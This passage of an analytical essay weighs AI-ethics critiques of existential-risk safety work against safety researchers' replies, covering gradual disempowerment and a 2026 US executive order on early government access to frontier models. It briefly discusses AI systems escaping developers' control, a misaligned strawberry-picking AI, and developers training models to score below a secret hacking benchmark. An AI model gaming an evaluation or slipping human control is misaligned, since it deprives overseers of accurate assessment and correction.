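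In a joint response, the four argued that the letter's supporters were worrying about imaginary future minds while companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. Mitchell said separately, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted a story about AI "that benefits the supporters of FLI". Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to FLI.

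The signatories did address who should decide, writing that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" (quoted in Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). Both groups therefore wanted to take decisions away from the companies, but they disagreed about which harms justified doing so.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements drive the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and descend from early twentieth-century eugenics, and that developers use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They also argue that nobody can list the tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, whereas an engineer can test a bridge because she knows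 what it has to carry. Their alternative, as Jaiswal (2025) summarizes it, is to build systems with a well-defined scope.

The historical argument is the weaker one. An idea's origins can help explain why rich donors like it, but they don't show whether a capable system would escape its developers' control, and many people who worry about that have no interest in a transhumanist utopia. The engineering argument is strong, and safety researchers make a similar one. A system built for one job meets fewer of the unforeseen circumstances that, in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account, make reward functions incomplete. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), including Mitchell, argue without relying on the historical argument that an emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to justify their goals.

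A more recent complaint is that warnings about danger sell products. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said was so good at hacking that only selected organisations could have it. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the announcement "a marketing post". She noted that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing security tools, and that withholding the model suited the company's "safety first" image. Two months later Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Khlaaf was right to ask for the comparison, but Anthropic's warning was more than marketing.

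### How safety researchers reply

Safety researchers usually answer that people can worry about present and future harms at the same time. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this in 2025, in survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which they still considered more pressing. The experiments measured public concern and did not test whether grants and legislators' time have shifted from immediate harms to existential risk.

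The other charge, that safety research serves the companies, fits poorly with how often the two have clashed. In 2024 the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, co-sponsored a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the most expensive models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The same year Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, where he had worked on governance, and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later dropped its threat to take them away. Anthony Aguirre, who runs FLI, said in *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026) that "just trust the companies" had "never been a viable policy".

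These cases don't clear the whole field of the critics' charge. Many safety researchers work for the companies they worry about. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly out of concern for safety, and it is now one of the companies whose power the critics want to limit. A researcher can sincerely oppose a company's policy and still make its products easier to control and therefore more profitable.

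### Corporations and institutions as misaligned agents

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang connected the two accounts in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed. Musk had described an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang observed that this machine behaves like a corporation, which pursues growth whether or not it should. He suggested that technology executives fear such a machine because they imagine it behaving like their own companies.

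Chiang meant this as a criticism of the executives, but the comparison also supports their fear. Companies pursue profit as a proxy and sometimes do great harm, even though they consist of people who can object, resign or talk to a journalist. If AI systems ran a company and pursued the same proxy, there would be fewer people who could object. The analogy can't show that anyone will build such systems, but it makes a badly chosen goal look like an ordinary problem.

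In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson use history to make a similar point. They argue that better technology doesn't automatically raise wages. Suppose ten workers make 100 chairs a day, and new machines let five workers make 120. Output per worker rises from 10 chairs to 24, but if a sixth worker would add nothing, the owner has no reason to compete for workers by paying more. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, British workers gained little from the first decades of industrialisation. Their wages rose substantially only after new technology created more jobs and workers gained power through unions and wider voting rights. Acemoglu and Johnson use standard economic reasoning to reach the political economists' conclusion that power helps decide who gains from a technology and which technologies people develop.

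Jan Kulveit and five co-authors brought this kind of analysis into safety research with *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that governments and markets serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing wages, and its citizens threaten a general strike unless it makes a reform that would cost 30% of revenue. The government gives in because the strike would cost it more. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and wage taxes supplied only 20%, the government would save money by letting the citizens strike. People could lose their influence in this way even if every AI system obeyed its owner.

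Citizens would still have votes, which might protect them even if the state no longer depended on them economically. Norway stayed democratic after it became rich from oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions. Kulveit and his co-authors also expect AI to weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state together, so that none of these could easily correct the others. Nobody has measured how much a state's dependence on its citizens protects them. The argument still gives safety researchers their own reason to ask who the principal is, because they fear that almost everyone will eventually lose control. Critics such as Gebru worry more about people who already have little control.

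### Who sees new models first?

Supporters of either account can cite the American government's response to Mythos. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs the National Security Agency to use a classified benchmark to decide which models are dangerous enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they select together with the government. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence.

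Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and a related model, Fable. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on future releases, according to AEI, a think tank. In between, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. It launched the model widely only after the administration reportedly approved. Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that these steps amount to a licensing system, because developers now know what may happen if they refuse a request. A White House official denied approving releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, a 2026 CNBC report.

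On one reading, the government is correcting an externality. A developer loses little if criminals use its model to attack a hospital, so it has too little reason to wait while others fix the weaknesses the model could exploit. Aguirre called the order "an important step in the right direction" and asked for a compulsory review that could block releases. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, wrote in Just Security that the benchmark was a sturdy foundation but that the non-binding review undermined it.

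J. Benton Heath, a legal scholar, gives the other reading in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, on the same website, by asking how the scheme divides power. A few leading companies help write the rules, and with the administration they choose who gets early access, possibly indefinitely. He expects this to entrench both the companies and the White House. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration finished the framework in August but showed it only to selected companies, largely leaving out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for it to be published, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

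Both readings can be correct about the same policy. Suppose a review prevents $1 billion of hacking damage and costs $200 million in delays. Suppose its secret rules also discourage a smaller rival whose lower prices would have saved customers $900 million. Of that, $700 million would have come out of the leading companies' profits, so society loses only the other $200 million. The review still leaves society $600 million better off, but it lets the leading companies keep $700 million that would otherwise have gone to their customers. A government that published its rules and reviewed the rival on the same terms might prevent the damage without protecting anyone's profits.

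### Evidence that would separate the readings

Companies' statements about the framework are weak evidence, because a company may support a rule because it thinks the rule is wise or because the rule hurts its rivals. The statements also conflict. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described an industry reeling from the plans, and OpenAI said this kind of government access shouldn't become "the long-term default", as Stratfor reported. But Heath cites an OpenAI executive who said the company would push for mandatory evaluations. The government's first target was also a leading company that it was already in a legal fight with. This counts against a simple account in which the biggest developers captured their regulator, though it is compatible with an administration that wants power over all of them. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026),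 in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, warn that AI companies' influence over regulation threatens the rule of law, but such influence in general doesn't show who gained from this framework.

Records of how officials apply the framework would be more useful. If officials are correcting a risk, they should treat models with equal hacking ability equally, whoever made them. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the withdrawal of Anthropic's models followed no formal testing or agreed threshold, so it seems to fail this test. Trusted partners should also mostly be organisations that need to defend themselves, such as the rural hospitals and local utilities that the order mentions. If the partners turn out to be mainly large customers and political allies, Heath's reading is stronger. Conner imagines an administration that gives one party's national committee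 early access before an election and refuses the other's.

Investigators could also count the flaws that software makers fixed during the 30 days and compare how long small and large developers waited. Changes in prices and in the number of new competitors would show whether the framework protected the leading companies, although other things also affect both.

Outsiders can't yet make most of these comparisons. Soon after the order, the administration asked the government's AI testing centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Tech Policy Press. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported. Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because developers might otherwise train their models to score below the threshold. But that reason doesn't apply to the criteria for choosing trusted partners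 or to the list of those chosen. The public is a principal here too, and the officials who run the review are its agents. As long as their choices are secret, the public can't tell whether they are reducing a risk or rewarding their friends.
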